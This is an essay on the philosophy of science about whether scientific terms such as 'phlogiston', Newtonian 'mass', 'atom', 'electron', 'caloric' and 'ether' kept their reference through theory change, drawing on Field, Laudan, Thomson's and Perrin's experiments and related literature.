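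To make the reassignment, we have to ignore some of what the old chemists believed. Schurz distinguishes the outer structure of a state or process from its inner structure. The outer structure is its causal relations to observable reactions and to other states that have counterparts, and the inner structure is what it consists of. Phlogiston theorists were right that dephlogistication has certain effects and that phlogistication reverses it, but wrong that it consists in a substance leaving. Modern chemistry preserves the claim that there is a process with these effects, but not the stronger claim that there is a substance whose release has them.

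The objection does not trouble structural realists such as Ladyman, whose case rests on preserved structure rather than on reference. John Worrall had made a similar case in 1989, writing that the continuity between Fresnel's theory of light and Maxwell's was "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*). Schurz and Votsis also defend structural realism, but more cautiously than Ladyman. They hold that successful theories can reveal only the structure of the unobservable world, but they do not claim that structure is more fundamental than objects.

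We may learn very little from structure alone, however. The mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell that purely structural knowledge of the world would be trivial, because very different things and relations can share one structure. Nespica applies a version of this argument to Worrall in *On the Unity and Continuity of Science*. Schurz's outer structure is less vulnerable, because it includes particular observable reactions such as dissolving in acid. But Stahl and Lavoisier could have agreed about those reactions. They disagreed about whether a substance leaves the metal, which belongs to the inner structure. So a mapping that preserves only the outer structure omits part of what Stahl clearly meant.

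## Newtonian mass and partial reference

Newton's "mass" has two counterparts in special relativity. A body's *proper mass* (or rest mass), m, is the mass it has for an observer who moves along with it. Its *relativistic mass* is

γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

v is the body's speed relative to the observer and c is the speed of light. For a body at rest γ is 1, so the two masses are equal.

Newtonian physicists could not have told relativistic mass from proper mass. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed γ exceeds 1 by about 5 parts in a billion. For an observer at rest relative to the Sun, a tonne of iron on the Earth has about 5 milligrams more relativistic mass than proper mass. Weighing the iron would not reveal this difference, because the weights on the other side of the balance move just as fast.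 At 0.6c, γ is 1.25, but nobody measured the mass of anything moving that fast until experiments on fast electrons began around 1900.

Norton thinks the agreement between Newtonian and relativistic mechanics at low speeds is enough to keep the referent the same, provided that the possible referents are sparse. Both theories give the Moon the same mass, up to tiny errors, so he concludes that they describe the same property. But a Newtonian figure for the Moon's mass fits its proper mass and its relativistic mass equally well, so the agreement can't show which of them Newton meant. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, illustrates his theorem with mass, but the theorem doesn't show which one Newton meant either.

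### Which laws each mass keeps

Suppose two bodies, each of proper mass 1, collide head-on at 0.6c and stick together. Each has a relativistic mass of 1.25, so the total is 2.5. Their momenta cancel, so the combined body is at rest. If no energy escapes, its relativistic mass is still 2.5, and because it is at rest, its proper mass is also 2.5, although the proper masses of the two bodies added up to only 2. The extra 0.5 comes from their kinetic energy, which is now inside the combined body, mostly as heat. For two one-kilogram lumps of clay that collide head-on, each moving at 10 metres per second, the gain is about a trillionth of a gram.

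A second observer travels alongside one of the bodies. For her that body is at rest and has a relativistic mass of 1, while the other approaches at about 0.88c and has a relativistic mass of 2.125, for a total of 3.125. After the collision she sees the combined body moving at 0.6c, with a relativistic mass of 2.5 × 1.25, which is again 3.125. So both observers find that total relativistic mass is conserved and agree about every proper mass, but they disagree about how much relativistic mass there is in total.

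In a sense, proper mass is also conserved. Sebens (2018), in *The Mass of the Gravitational Field*, explains that an isolated system keeps the same proper mass throughout such a process, but that this mass is not the sum of the proper masses of its parts. Taken as one system, the two bodies already had a proper mass of 2.5 before they met. Newtonians had no reason to distinguish the mass of a system from the sum of the masses of its parts, because they took the two to be equal.

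Neither candidate keeps the law that force equals mass times acceleration. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) gives the ratio of force to acceleration as γ³m along the direction of motion and γm across it. At 0.6c, a body is therefore harder to speed up (1.95m) than to deflect (1.25m). The law that force is the rate of change of momentum survives, as the University of Stuttgart's *Lecture 10* shows, but with momentum equal to γmv instead of mv.

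### Field's argument

In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but "partially denoted" each of them, a phrase Rivadulla quotes. Field explains the reasoning in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older phrase, "heavier than." People before Newton did not distinguish weight from mass, so one can ask which of the two the phrase referred to. They used it almost entirely for things near the ground, where whatever has more mass also has more weight. Some of their remarks fit mass better, but probably about as many fit weight better, and no third relation is a better candidate. If the phrase referred to nothing, nobody before Newton ever said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe.

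Field concludes that "heavier than" partially referred to both relations: having more mass and having more weight. A 10-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram stone on the Earth but only about a third of the weight, so there is no fact about which was heavier in the old sense. If both stones are on the Earth, the 10-kilogram stone has more mass and more weight, so the old statement that it is heavier is true.

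Einstein then distinguished two meanings of "more massive than", as Newton had with "heavier than". The phrase could mean having more rest mass or more relativistic mass, which is momentum per unit of velocity. For example, a stationary body with a rest mass of 1.1 has more rest mass than a body with a rest mass of 1 moving at 0.6c, but less relativistic mass.

Field's rule for sentences with such words is that a sentence is true if it is true under every candidate, false if it is false under every candidate, and otherwise neither. It gives these results for "mass":

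| Newtonian statement | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | true | true | true |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | false | true | neither |
| Force is mass times acceleration at any speed | false | false | false |

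If we join the statement about observers to the statement about momentum with "and", the result is false under both candidates. By the rule, the combined statement is therefore false, even though neither half is. So a modern physicist can say that Newton's mechanics as a whole is false without deciding which of these two principles was mistaken.

Field does not find it credible that there is a fact about which mass Newton meant but that we can't discover it. He accepts that some facts are out of reach, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole, but he does not think the meaning of "heavier than" is like that. This seems right, because we could know everything Newtonians said and measured and still have no reason to choose one mass over the other, and it is hard to see what else could make one answer correct.

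### The reply that Newton meant proper mass

In 1977 John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field that there is strong evidence the Newtonian term "mass" refers to proper mass. Rivadulla agrees, and uses the point against Kuhn and Feyerabend, who had contrasted Newton's mass with Einstein's. Feyerabend had said that classical mass belongs to the body itself, whereas relativistic mass depends on the frame of reference. Rivadulla answers that proper mass also belongs to the body itself, and that the referent therefore did not change.

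This shows that relativity contains a quantity with the feature Feyerabend thought was missing, but proper mass still lacks others that Newton relied on. McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, accepts this. He holds that Newton's "mass" referred to rest (proper) mass, and concludes that Newton was wrong to think that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.

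The statement about momentum is less of a problem for proper mass than the table suggests. The momentum γmv is relativistic mass times v, but it is also proper mass times γv. The quantity γv is a kind of velocity too, namely the distance a body covers as measured by the observer divided by the time elapsed on a clock the body carries. Newtonians assumed that all good clocks agree, so their word "velocity" fits v and γv equally well. If we pair proper mass with γv and relativistic mass with v, "momentum is mass times velocity" is true under both interpretations, so it is true by Field's rule. Field allows such pairings, since he thinks the candidates for one word can depend on what we choose for another.

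Two principles remain to be weighed, that mass is the same for every observer and that the masses of a system's parts add up to the mass of the whole. Newton's definition does not settle which should take priority. Lange (2001), in *The Most Famous Equation*, quotes the first definition of the *Principia*, in which mass is the quantity of matter, arising jointly from density and volume. The amount of matter in a stone presumably does not depend on who is observing it, which favours proper mass. But the matter in two stones should be the sum of the matter in each, which favours relativistic mass.

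The definition also suggests a candidate that Field left out: the sum of the proper masses of a body's atoms. This sum is the same for every observer, and the sum for a whole body equals the total of the sums for its parts. It differs from the body's proper mass because, as Sebens (2017) notes in *Forces on Fields*, the proper masses of the particles in a gas do not add up to the proper mass of the gas. Heating a litre of water from freezing to boiling adds no atoms, but it raises the water's proper mass by about 5 billionths of a gram. This makes the water slightly harder to accelerate, so the sum over atoms is not an exact measure of resistance to force. But no Newtonian could have detected the discrepancy, and one who took the definition seriously might well have said that the hot water contained no more matter than before.

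Earman and Fine's best evidence is probably that Newtonians spoke of a body's mass without specifying an observer, even though they knew that its velocity depends on what it is measured against. This counts against reading their "mass" as relativistic mass, though not against reading it as the sum over atoms. But Newtonians could equally well have left out the observer because they had never found a case where it mattered, which weakens the evidence.

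### McLeish's disjunctive version

Field's rule works well for "mass" because all the candidates are real quantities. It is less helpful with "dephlogisticated air", where the choice is between oxygen and nothing. If the term refers to nothing, Priestley's remark that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air is not true, so the remark is true under only one of the two candidates.

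Christina McLeish proposed in 2006 that such terms partly refer and partly fail to refer. She thinks the grounds for saying they referred are often as strong as the grounds for saying they did not, so choosing either answer would be arbitrary. Her version of partial reference is disjunctive: a sentence is true if it is true under at least one candidate referent. Priestley's remark is therefore true, because it is true of oxygen.

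But a sentence and its negation can now both be true. "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is true because it holds for proper mass, and its negation is true because it holds for relativistic mass. A defender can point out that no single candidate makes both sentences true together, so the contradiction itself is never true. But then we can no longer infer "A and B" from A and B separately, a step that most scientific reasoning uses constantly.

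The disjunctive rule, which counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one interpretation, can also make old theories true too easily. McLeish holds that we often cannot tell which descriptions fixed a term's reference and which merely expressed beliefs about the referent. If we therefore allow a separate interpretation for each description, on which the term refers to whatever fits it, then the old theory's statement that the referent fits that description is true on that interpretation if the term refers at all. The rule would then count statements as true without any test, even when they ought to need testing.

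Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls the result "a deeply confused semantics for realism" and returns to Kitcher's account, in which different uses of a word can have different referents. That helps with "dephlogisticated air", because on some occasions Priestley was clearly talking about the gas in front of him. It helps much less with "mass", because whenever a Newtonian weighed or pushed something, the thing had both masses, and the difference between them was too small for him to notice. Field's rule works better here because it leaves open only the sentences for which the choice between the masses matters.

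### What physicists' preference shows

Most physicists now use "mass" for proper mass, but this preference is fairly recent, so it is weak evidence that Newton used the word that way. Rivadulla reports that the physicist Lev Okun traced the idea that mass depends on velocity to Hendrik Lorentz in 1899 and blamed Wolfgang Pauli's 1921 book on relativity for keeping it alive. Max Born still wrote in 1962 that a body's mass becomes infinite at the speed of light. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, dates the decline of relativistic mass to the preceding fifteen years and attributes it to a series of journal articles and the habits of particle physicists. He describes the debate as one about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners.

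Okun campaigned against relativistic mass for years, and in *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year* he writes of a "virus infected community". *Relativistic mass and modern physics* (2011) is more permissive, allowing anyone who finds a special name for γm useful to use it.

Both sides have appealed to a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against using relativistic mass because, he said, it cannot be clearly defined. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov defends the concept and argues that the usual English translation makes the advice sound stricter than it was by rendering the German *daneben* ("besides") as "instead of". In either translation, Einstein was advising on how to present relativity.

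Later usage is not evidence of what Newton meant. If it were, we would have had to conclude in 1930 that he probably meant relativistic mass and in 2010 that he meant proper mass, although nothing he wrote had changed. How speakers react to a correction, however, is usually good evidence of meaning. When physicists learned that the two masses differ, many first said that mass increases with speed, and their successors said that it doesn't. This divided reaction supports Field.

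The present preference may not be final either. In *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, Duerr and Pitts (2026) argue that a single quantity combining energy and momentum replaces mass as a fundamental notion in relativistic field theory, which describes matter and radiation by quantities spread over space and time. They call the energy a system has when its total momentum is zero the successor of mass, because it plays some but not all of the roles of Newton's mass.

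Field also allows that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, in which case some of our own words are already indeterminate. The philosopher Steve Leeds accepts that the words of earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that ours can, apparently because "'mass' refers to mass" is trivially true when we say it. Field replies that "refers" may be indeterminate too, with its interpretation depending on how we interpret "mass". The sentence is then true whichever quantity we choose, so its truth does not show that "mass" refers determinately to one of them. Light may already be an example. Sebens points out that one can define the density of its proper mass in two ways. Adding up the proper masses of the photons gives zero everywhere, but calculating the density of proper mass from the density of energy and momentum can give a nonzero value.

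### Ties between mappings

None of these authors ranks the mappings by length, and by the definition of economy used so far there is no clear winner. "Mass is proper mass" and "mass is relativistic mass" are equally short if both names belong to the new theory's vocabulary. If we have to spell the two quantities out, the ranking depends on where we start:

| Starting from | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
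|---|---|---|
| proper mass m and speed v | m | m/√(1 − v²/c²) |
| energy E and momentum p | √(E²/c² − p²)/c | E/c² |

Proper mass is simpler in the first row and relativistic mass in the second. Duerr and Pitts hold that energy and momentum are fundamental, which would make the second row the natural one, but they choose rest-energy as the successor of mass. Rivadulla invokes Ockham's razor and dismisses relativistic mass as redundant. Redundancy may be a good reason to leave relativistic mass out of a textbook, but it isn't evidence about what Newton's "mass" referred to.

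Some ties are more complete than this one. Field borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a community cut off from the rest of us develops the theory of complex numbers. We call the two square roots of −1 "i" and "−i", and they write them as "/" and "\\". Because they treat the two roots as different, a translator who matches "/" with i must match "\\" with −i, but she could equally do the reverse. Swapping i and −i throughout mathematics leaves every true sentence true, so nothing the community says about these numbers could favour one translation, and neither translation would cause an error in calculation.

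Translating a Newtonian's word "mass" as "proper mass" or as "relativistic mass" gives nearly the same values only for slow bodies. For a body of proper mass 1 moving at 0.6c, the first translation gives 1 and the second gives 1.25. A translator who chooses between them by tossing a coin is therefore deciding how to extend the word to fast bodies, and her choice affects the numbers that people relying on her translation will get.

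## Atom and electron after their definitions proved false

"Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", but chemists kept it after physicists found, at the end of the nineteenth century, that atoms have parts. Physicists first used "electron" for an amount of charge, then for a tiny body with a definite path, and now use it for something that has no definite path. Newtonians' measurements could not distinguish between the two candidates for what "mass" referred to. The experiments on atoms and electrons are more informative, because several unrelated methods gave figures that agreed when they could easily have disagreed.

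### Chemical atoms and uncuttable ones

In the fifth century BC, Leucippus and Democritus taught that everything consists of indivisible particles called atoms. In 1808 John Dalton used atoms to explain the proportions in which elements combine. A hundred grams of carbon combine with about 133 grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide, and with about 267 grams, twice as much, to make carbon dioxide. Dalton proposed that each carbon atom joins with one oxygen atom in the first gas and with two in the second. He also believed, wrongly, that atoms of an element cannot be split and that they all weigh the same.

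There are two obvious ways to map Dalton's word to modern physics:

- An atom is a particle without parts.
- An atom is the smallest unit of a chemical element.

Both rules are short, so the simpler one is the one that needs fewer exceptions. As far as anyone knows, electrons and quarks (the particles that make up protons and neutrons) have no parts. An ordinary hydrogen atom contains four of these particles, and an ordinary oxygen atom contains 56. So under the first rule there are no atoms of hydrogen or oxygen, and every statement about how many atoms of one element combine with how many of another needs its own correction. The second rule leaves those statements as they are.

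Dalton's stated reason for choosing the word "atom" supports the first rule, but his use of it supports the second. In notes for lectures he gave in 1810, he explained that he preferred "atom" to "particle" because it includes the notion of indivisibility. Yet he also spoke of "compound atoms", such as the smallest particle of carbon dioxide. He admitted that one can divide such an atom, but said that it is then no longer carbon dioxide. In practice, he used "atom" for whatever one cannot divide without changing the substance. A hydrogen atom still meets that condition, since its parts are not hydrogen.

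Later chemists made the distinction explicit, well before anyone had found a part of an atom. In 1867 August Kekulé wrote that he did not believe in atoms if the word meant indivisible particles of matter. He did believe in chemical atoms, meaning particles that chemical reactions do not divide, and he expected a theory of their composition to change little in chemistry. J. J. Thomson noted in *Cathode Rays* (1897) that many chemists had looked favourably on the idea that the atoms of all the elements are clusters of smaller atoms of a single kind. William Prout had suggested early in the century that the smaller atoms were hydrogen. Chemists who took this idea seriously cannot have thought "divisible atom" was a contradiction.

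Not everyone separated the two ideas. In 1873 James Clerk Maxwell opened a lecture by defining an atom as a body that nobody can cut in two. Other scientists doubted that atoms existed, so they had no firm view about what atoms were. Arabatzis writes in *Hidden entities and experimental practice* that many of them thought of atoms as "dispensable fictions". But the evidence from chemists fairly clearly favours the simpler rule.

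The same rule works badly for Democritus. He had no laws of combination to explain, and he wanted division to stop somewhere. If his word referred to anything, particles without parts are a better candidate than the units of chemical elements. In *Experimental Contact with Electrons*, the historian of science Alan Chalmers concludes that scientific atomism is a legacy of experiments going back to the seventeenth century, not of Greek theories of matter. If he is right, we have little reason to expect one mapping to suit both Dalton and Democritus.

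### Perrin's counts

Physicists discovered the electron, a part of the atom, about ten years before the French physicist Jean Perrin's experiments convinced most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist. Perrin wanted to know how many molecules are in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen.

One of Perrin's methods used tiny grains of resin in water, which thin out with height as air does. In one series of measurements, the number of grains halved about every 0.03 millimetres, whereas the density of air halves about every 6 kilometres. A grain's weight in water was therefore about 200 million times the weight of an air molecule. Perrin could work out the weight of a grain, and from that the weight of a molecule and the number of molecules in a mole, which he put at about 6.8 × 10²³.

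In 1913 he compared this with figures from other phenomena. The viscosity of gases gave about 6.2 × 10²³. The spectrum of heat radiation gave about 6.4 × 10²³, as did the helium that radium emits. All thirteen of his figures lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. If there were no molecules, it would be a remarkable coincidence for such different phenomena to give nearly the same number.

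The counts also fit only the second mapping. Chemists held that a gram of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen contain equal numbers of atoms, and Perrin's number is how many atoms each contains. If we count particles without parts instead, the oxygen contains 14 times as many as the hydrogen.

### Several uses of "electron"

The word "electron" was in use before anyone identified the particle. From the 1870s the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney argued that there is a smallest amount of electricity, the amount that passes through a solution for each hydrogen atom released. He named this amount the "electron" in 1891, as Nola recounts in *The Optimistic Meta-Induction and Ontological Continuity* (2008).

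Physicists still use Stoney's quantity, but they call it the elementary charge. So the shortest possible mapping, which leaves the word "electron" unchanged, misreports what he meant. Chalmers points out that Stoney used the word for both positive and negative amounts of charge. A hydrogen ion, which contains no electrons in the modern sense, carries one positive electron in Stoney's sense.

Joseph Larmor borrowed the word "electron" in 1894 for twisted structures in the ether, which he thought were the building blocks of all matter. Nola concludes that Larmor's word referred to nothing and could not have meant the same as Stoney's. Meanwhile, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory in which small charged particles produce and respond to electric and magnetic fields. He called them "ions" because he assumed they were the charged atoms that carry current through solutions.

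### Thomson's measurements

Cathode rays come from the negative terminal of a glass tube that contains very little gas, and they make the glass glow where they strike it. Most German physicists thought the rays were a process in the ether. Others thought they were streams of charged particles. In 1895 Perrin showed that negative charge builds up where the rays land, but this did not settle the matter because the charged particles might have had no more to do with the rays, as Thomson put it, than a rifle ball has with the flash of the rifle.

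The objection was in effect that "whatever makes the glass glow" and "whatever carries the charge" might refer to different things. Thomson therefore placed his charge collector to one side and used a magnet to bend the rays towards it. The collector received a large negative charge when the rays reached its slit and almost none when they overshot it, so the charge followed the same path as the glow.

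He then measured the ratio of the particles' mass m to their charge e in two ways. In the first, he caught the rays in a collector and measured their total charge Q and the heat W that they produced. He also measured I, the strength of a magnetic field multiplied by the radius of the circle into which it bent the rays. If N particles arrive at speed v, then

Ne = Q, ½Nmv² = W and mv/e = I,

and therefore m/e = I²Q/2W.

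In the second method, he passed the rays between two charged plates of length l and measured the angle θ through which an electric field F deflected them. He then found the magnetic field H that would deflect them by the same angle. These measurements give

v = F/H and m/e = H²l/Fθ.

Thomson's second method gave a mass-to-charge ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in his units, and two of the three tubes he used for the first method gave about 0.4 to 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. He thought the lower figures were too small because charge had leaked from the collector, but they are closer to the modern value of 0.57 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio for a hydrogen ion is about 10⁻⁴, hundreds of times larger than any of these. Changing the gas in the tube or the metal of the cathode made no significant difference.

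### How physicists identified the particles

Thomson, in *On the Masses of the Ions in Gases at Low Pressures* (1899), extended the comparison to particles from a zinc plate under ultraviolet light and from a glowing carbon filament. By then Pieter Zeeman, who worked in Lorentz's laboratory, had put a sodium flame between the poles of a magnet and found that its spectral lines broadened. Lorentz explained this by supposing that the light came from vibrating charged particles, whose frequency the magnet shifts by an amount that depends on e/m. Zeeman's value of e/m was about a thousand times what Lorentz expected for charged atoms, and Lorentz told him that it looked "really bad". The two soon concluded that the particles were parts of atoms.

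The figures for e/m, in millions of electromagnetic units per gram, were:

| Source of the particles | e/m |
|---|---|
| cathode rays (Thomson) | 5 |
| cathode rays (Philipp Lenard) | 6.4 |
| zinc under ultraviolet light (Thomson) | 7.3 |
| glowing carbon filament (Thomson) | 8.7 |
| sodium atoms in a flame (Zeeman) | about 10 |
| hydrogen ions in a solution, for comparison | 0.01 |
| modern value for the electron | 17.6 |

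The measurements vary considerably and are all too low. But they are good enough to identify the particle because the candidates are so far apart, which makes them a sparse set in Norton's sense. The muon is the next lightest of the particles with the same negative charge that physicists have discovered since. It is about 207 times as heavy as the electron, so its e/m is about 0.085 million. The midpoint by ratio between the muon's e/m and the electron's is about 1.2 million, and even the lowest measurement is four times that.

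A high e/m could mean a large charge instead of a small mass, so Thomson also measured the charge. He let particles from an illuminated zinc plate drift through moist air and expanded the air suddenly, so a water droplet formed around each one. He calculated the droplets' size from how fast they fell, and their number from their size and the total amount of water. From that number and the electric current, he calculated the charge on each particle, which was about the same as the charge on a hydrogen ion. The particles therefore had about a thousandth the mass of a hydrogen atom.

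The agreement is evidence that the particles from these sources were the same. It is also evidence of what Thomson meant by his term, because he used the agreement to decide where the term applied. From the value for the carbon filament, he concluded that its particles were "of the same nature" as those in cathode rays.

Thomson still called the particles "corpuscles" in his 1906 Nobel lecture (reprinted by Le Moyne College). George FitzGerald had suggested in 1897 that cathode rays were "free electrons", as an alternative to Thomson's theory, because he doubted that atoms were breaking up into corpuscles. Other physicists adopted FitzGerald's word and eventually Thomson's view that the particles are parts of atoms. By 1901 Walter Kaufmann was lecturing publicly on how the concept of electrons had developed (translated in *The story of the electron (1901)*, on the physics blog Skulls in the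 Stars, 2023).

### What Thomson meant by "corpuscle"

In 1897 Thomson introduced "corpuscles" as a short name for the "primordial atoms" from which he thought all the chemical elements were built. Electrons do not fit that description, since most of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. Nola therefore regards "corpuscles" as ambiguous. The word refers to electrons if its referent need only satisfy Thomson's experimental descriptions, but to nothing if the referent must satisfy all his hypotheses, including that corpuscles are the only constituents of matter.

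Thomson's 1899 paper gives good reason to prefer the experimental reading. In it he reintroduces the word "corpuscle" and says that a corpuscle has the mass of the negative particles he had measured. He presents the wider theory of how atoms contain corpuscles as a working hypothesis, and says he cannot yet tell whether their mass is entirely an effect of their charge. He evidently expected to keep using the word whatever the answer was. The sentence that introduced "corpuscles" in 1897 is as hard to interpret as the one in which Priestley named dephlogisticated air, but Thomson's later usage is much clearer.

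### What physicists gave up and what they kept

Thomson's method gave only the average charge of a cloud of droplets, so it did not prove that charge comes in equal units. *Are There Really Electrons?* (Franklin 1997) describes how Robert Millikan supplied that proof from 1909 by timing single oil drops as they fell and as an electric field pulled them up. The charge on a drop always changed by a small whole number of units. From the size of the unit, Millikan calculated that an electron has 1/1845 of the mass of a hydrogen atom, compared with the modern figure of 1/1837.

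In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom moves in one of a fixed set of orbits and emits light only when it jumps between them. The frequencies of hydrogen's light should then depend on the constant

2π²me⁴/h³,

where h is Planck's constant. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, and the measured value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵. With better figures for e, m and h, Millikan later got 3.294 × 10¹⁵. He took this as evidence that the orbits were real, at least until someone could derive the equation in another way.

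About a decade after Bohr's proposal, Erwin Schrödinger published an equation that contains the same electron mass m and charge e and predicts the same frequencies, but does not give the electron an orbit. Franklin observes that Bohr and Millikan had used the successful prediction to support the orbits. They had not used it to argue that electrons exist, because they thought earlier experiments had already established that. This suggests that moving in an orbit was something they believed about electrons and not part of what they meant by the word.

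Other beliefs did not survive either:

| Early belief about electrons | What became of it |
|---|---|
| They have one unit of negative charge | Physicists kept it |
| They have about 1/1840 of the mass of a hydrogen atom | Physicists kept it |
| They are parts of every kind of atom | Physicists kept it |
| They always have a definite position and momentum | Quantum mechanics contradicts it |
| They are particles and not waves | Experiments in the 1920s showed that they also behave as waves |
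| One can always say where they are and count them | Relativistic quantum field theory contradicts it |

Hao adds that even the electron's charge and mass are now controversial, whereas Franklin says that both have stayed the same. They probably mean different things. In quantum field theory, which treats electrons as disturbances of a field that fills space, the effective charge depends on the energy at which it is measured, and is about 3 per cent larger in collisions at around 90 billion electronvolts than at ordinary energies. Thomson and Millikan measured the charge at ordinary energies, and the accepted value there has changed only because measurements have improved.

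### Applying Hao's conditions to the zinc plate

Hao's account says that a description can stay true after a change of theory if it includes the conditions of the experiment. Thomson's experiment with ultraviolet light is a good test, because it seems to depend on electrons having definite paths. The instructions are roughly as follows:

1. Place a polished zinc plate a few millimetres from a wire grating, in a tube with a hundredth of a millimetre of mercury of gas pressure.
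2. Shine ultraviolet light on the plate, and apply a voltage V that pulls negative particles towards the grating.
3. Apply a magnetic field H across their path, which makes them curve back towards the plate.
4. Lower the voltage until the magnet begins to reduce the charge that reaches the grating.

At that voltage the particles only just cross the gap d, so

e/m = 2V/d²H².

Thomson derived this formula by treating each particle as a small body moving along a curve. According to quantum mechanics, no electron follows an exact curve, but at 90 volts an electron's wavelength is only about a twenty-millionth of a 3-millimetre gap. Thomson's description is therefore far more accurate in this apparatus than his measurements, and anyone who follows his instructions today will still detect electrons.

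The low pressure is essential to the description. Thomson warned that at ordinary pressures several molecules gather round each charge, so the same lamp and plate produce carriers heavier than a molecule. The zinc and the lamp are not essential. Hao lets speakers include irrelevant conditions, but physicists still need to find out which ones are irrelevant, and they can do this by comparing experiments. The glowing filament, for example, gave nearly the same e/m without zinc or ultraviolet light.

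### One electron or a series of representations

Putnam raised the worry that "electron" might have changed its referent each time physicists changed their theory of electrons. Arabatzis's *Representing Electrons* is a biography of the electron's representation, meaning what physicists said and believed about the electron. He argues that large changes in the representation do not undermine the electron's stable identity. Bain's review of the book explains that Arabatzis identifies the meaning of "electron" with the set of features that a theory attributes to electrons. By that definition, the meaning certainly changed. But Arabatzis thinks one can still be a realist about electrons if a core of those features survives, particularly those that physicists determined by experiment.

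Jonathan Bain and John Norton had earlier defended a stronger claim, which Nola summarises. They hold that physicists keep adding to a list of the electron's stable properties. The list began with charge and the charge-to-mass ratio, and later included spin and the exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. Bain and Norton also look for a common structure, which they define as the smallest part of the latest theory that can explain why the earlier theories succeeded. For the electron, this is the Hamiltonian, a function that gives the energy of a system. In *induction and confirmation*, Norton says the case illustrates a version of structural realism.

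On both accounts, some properties survived. They differ mainly over what this entitles us to believe. Arabatzis leaves open why we should trust the surviving core more than the beliefs physicists dropped, and says a biographer of representations need not answer that question. Bain replies in his review that this offers little to someone who wants good reasons to think the core describes something real.

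If we can identify the core only by looking back from present physics, it is also poor evidence of what anyone meant in 1899. This is a problem for Bain and Norton's structure, which they define in terms of the latest theory. Nola adds that the Hamiltonian differs from one theory to the next, so electrons satisfy the older versions only imperfectly. The problem is less serious for the stable properties, because Thomson had picked out much of the core before anyone knew which of his beliefs would last. He wrote in 1899 that the particles' mass and charge stay the same whatever gas they come from and however one produces them, and he gave this as his reason for thinking the particles fundamental.

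The mapping that kept the measurements therefore also kept the referent of Thomson's "corpuscle", and the corresponding mapping for "atom" kept what most chemists had used that word for. That mapping did not keep all their beliefs about atoms, so on Arabatzis's definition it lost part of the meaning.

Physicists who looked for Thomson's particle in a flame, a hot filament and a sheet of zinc kept finding something with roughly the same ratio of charge to mass. Phlogiston theorists also had several ways to identify their substance, but these did not lead to the same thing, since a metal gives off inflammable air in acid but not when it turns into calx.

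## Caloric and the luminiferous ether

Until about 1850, most physicists explained heat by caloric, a weightless fluid thought to flow from hot bodies to cold ones. For most of the nineteenth century, they explained light as waves in the luminiferous (light-bearing) ether, a medium thought to fill all space. Both theories made precise predictions that turned out to be right, but physicists later dropped both terms, and philosophers usually say that neither referred to anything. If so, a theory can succeed even though its main term has no referent.

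### Laudan's argument from success

The no-miracles argument for scientific realism starts from the fact that science works. Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that does not make this success a miracle. The argument has four steps:

1. Theories in the mature sciences predict well.
2. If a theory's central terms refer and its claims are approximately true, we should expect it to predict well.
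3. Nothing else explains its success nearly as well.
4. So the central terms of successful theories probably refer, and the theories are probably close to the truth.

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) accepts the first step but argues against the second, pointing out that theories whose terms refer often fail. Realists themselves hold that "atom" referred in the eighteenth century, but the atomic theory of chemistry did so badly then that most chemists abandoned it. The theory that continents move did badly for about thirty years before geologists accepted a heavily modified version.

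He argues against the conclusion by listing a dozen theories that succeeded although, as far as we can now tell, their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether. The ether is his best case. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory implied that the shadow of a small disc has a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd until the spot was observed.

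A realist could retreat to the claim that only some of a successful theory's central terms refer. Laudan answers that this is too weak, because realists also want new theories to preserve the referents of old ones, and they have no reason to demand this of a term that may not refer to anything.

Laudan relies on present theories to judge which terms on his list were empty. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, restates the challenge without relying on them. Successful theories of the same subject have contradicted one another on fundamental points, so at most one can be true. This makes success poor evidence of truth. It is less clearly a problem for reference, because two theories can contradict each other about the same thing. We therefore need separate arguments to settle whether "caloric" and "ether" were empty.

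### What caloric explained

Hugh Callendar defended the caloric theory in his presidential address to the Physical Society of London, *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* (1911), long after physicists had given it up. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that made bodies expand, warmed them, and melted or boiled them. Ice stays at the same temperature while it melts, so in this theory the caloric that enters it must become "latent", meaning that a thermometer no longer registers it.

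Friction was a problem for the caloric theory because it seems to produce heat from nothing. Defenders of caloric replied that rubbing grinds latent caloric out of the material. In 1798 Count Rumford turned a blunt borer against metal and brought 12 kilograms of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours, while producing only about 270 grams of metal powder. He also showed that the powder needed as much heat as the same weight of solid metal to warm by one degree. Callendar thinks this made the defenders' reply extremely improbable without quite refuting it, since Rumford could not measure the total heat in the powder. According to the physicist Mendoza, physicists at the time thought such experiments enriched the caloric theory, which reached its height only afterwards.

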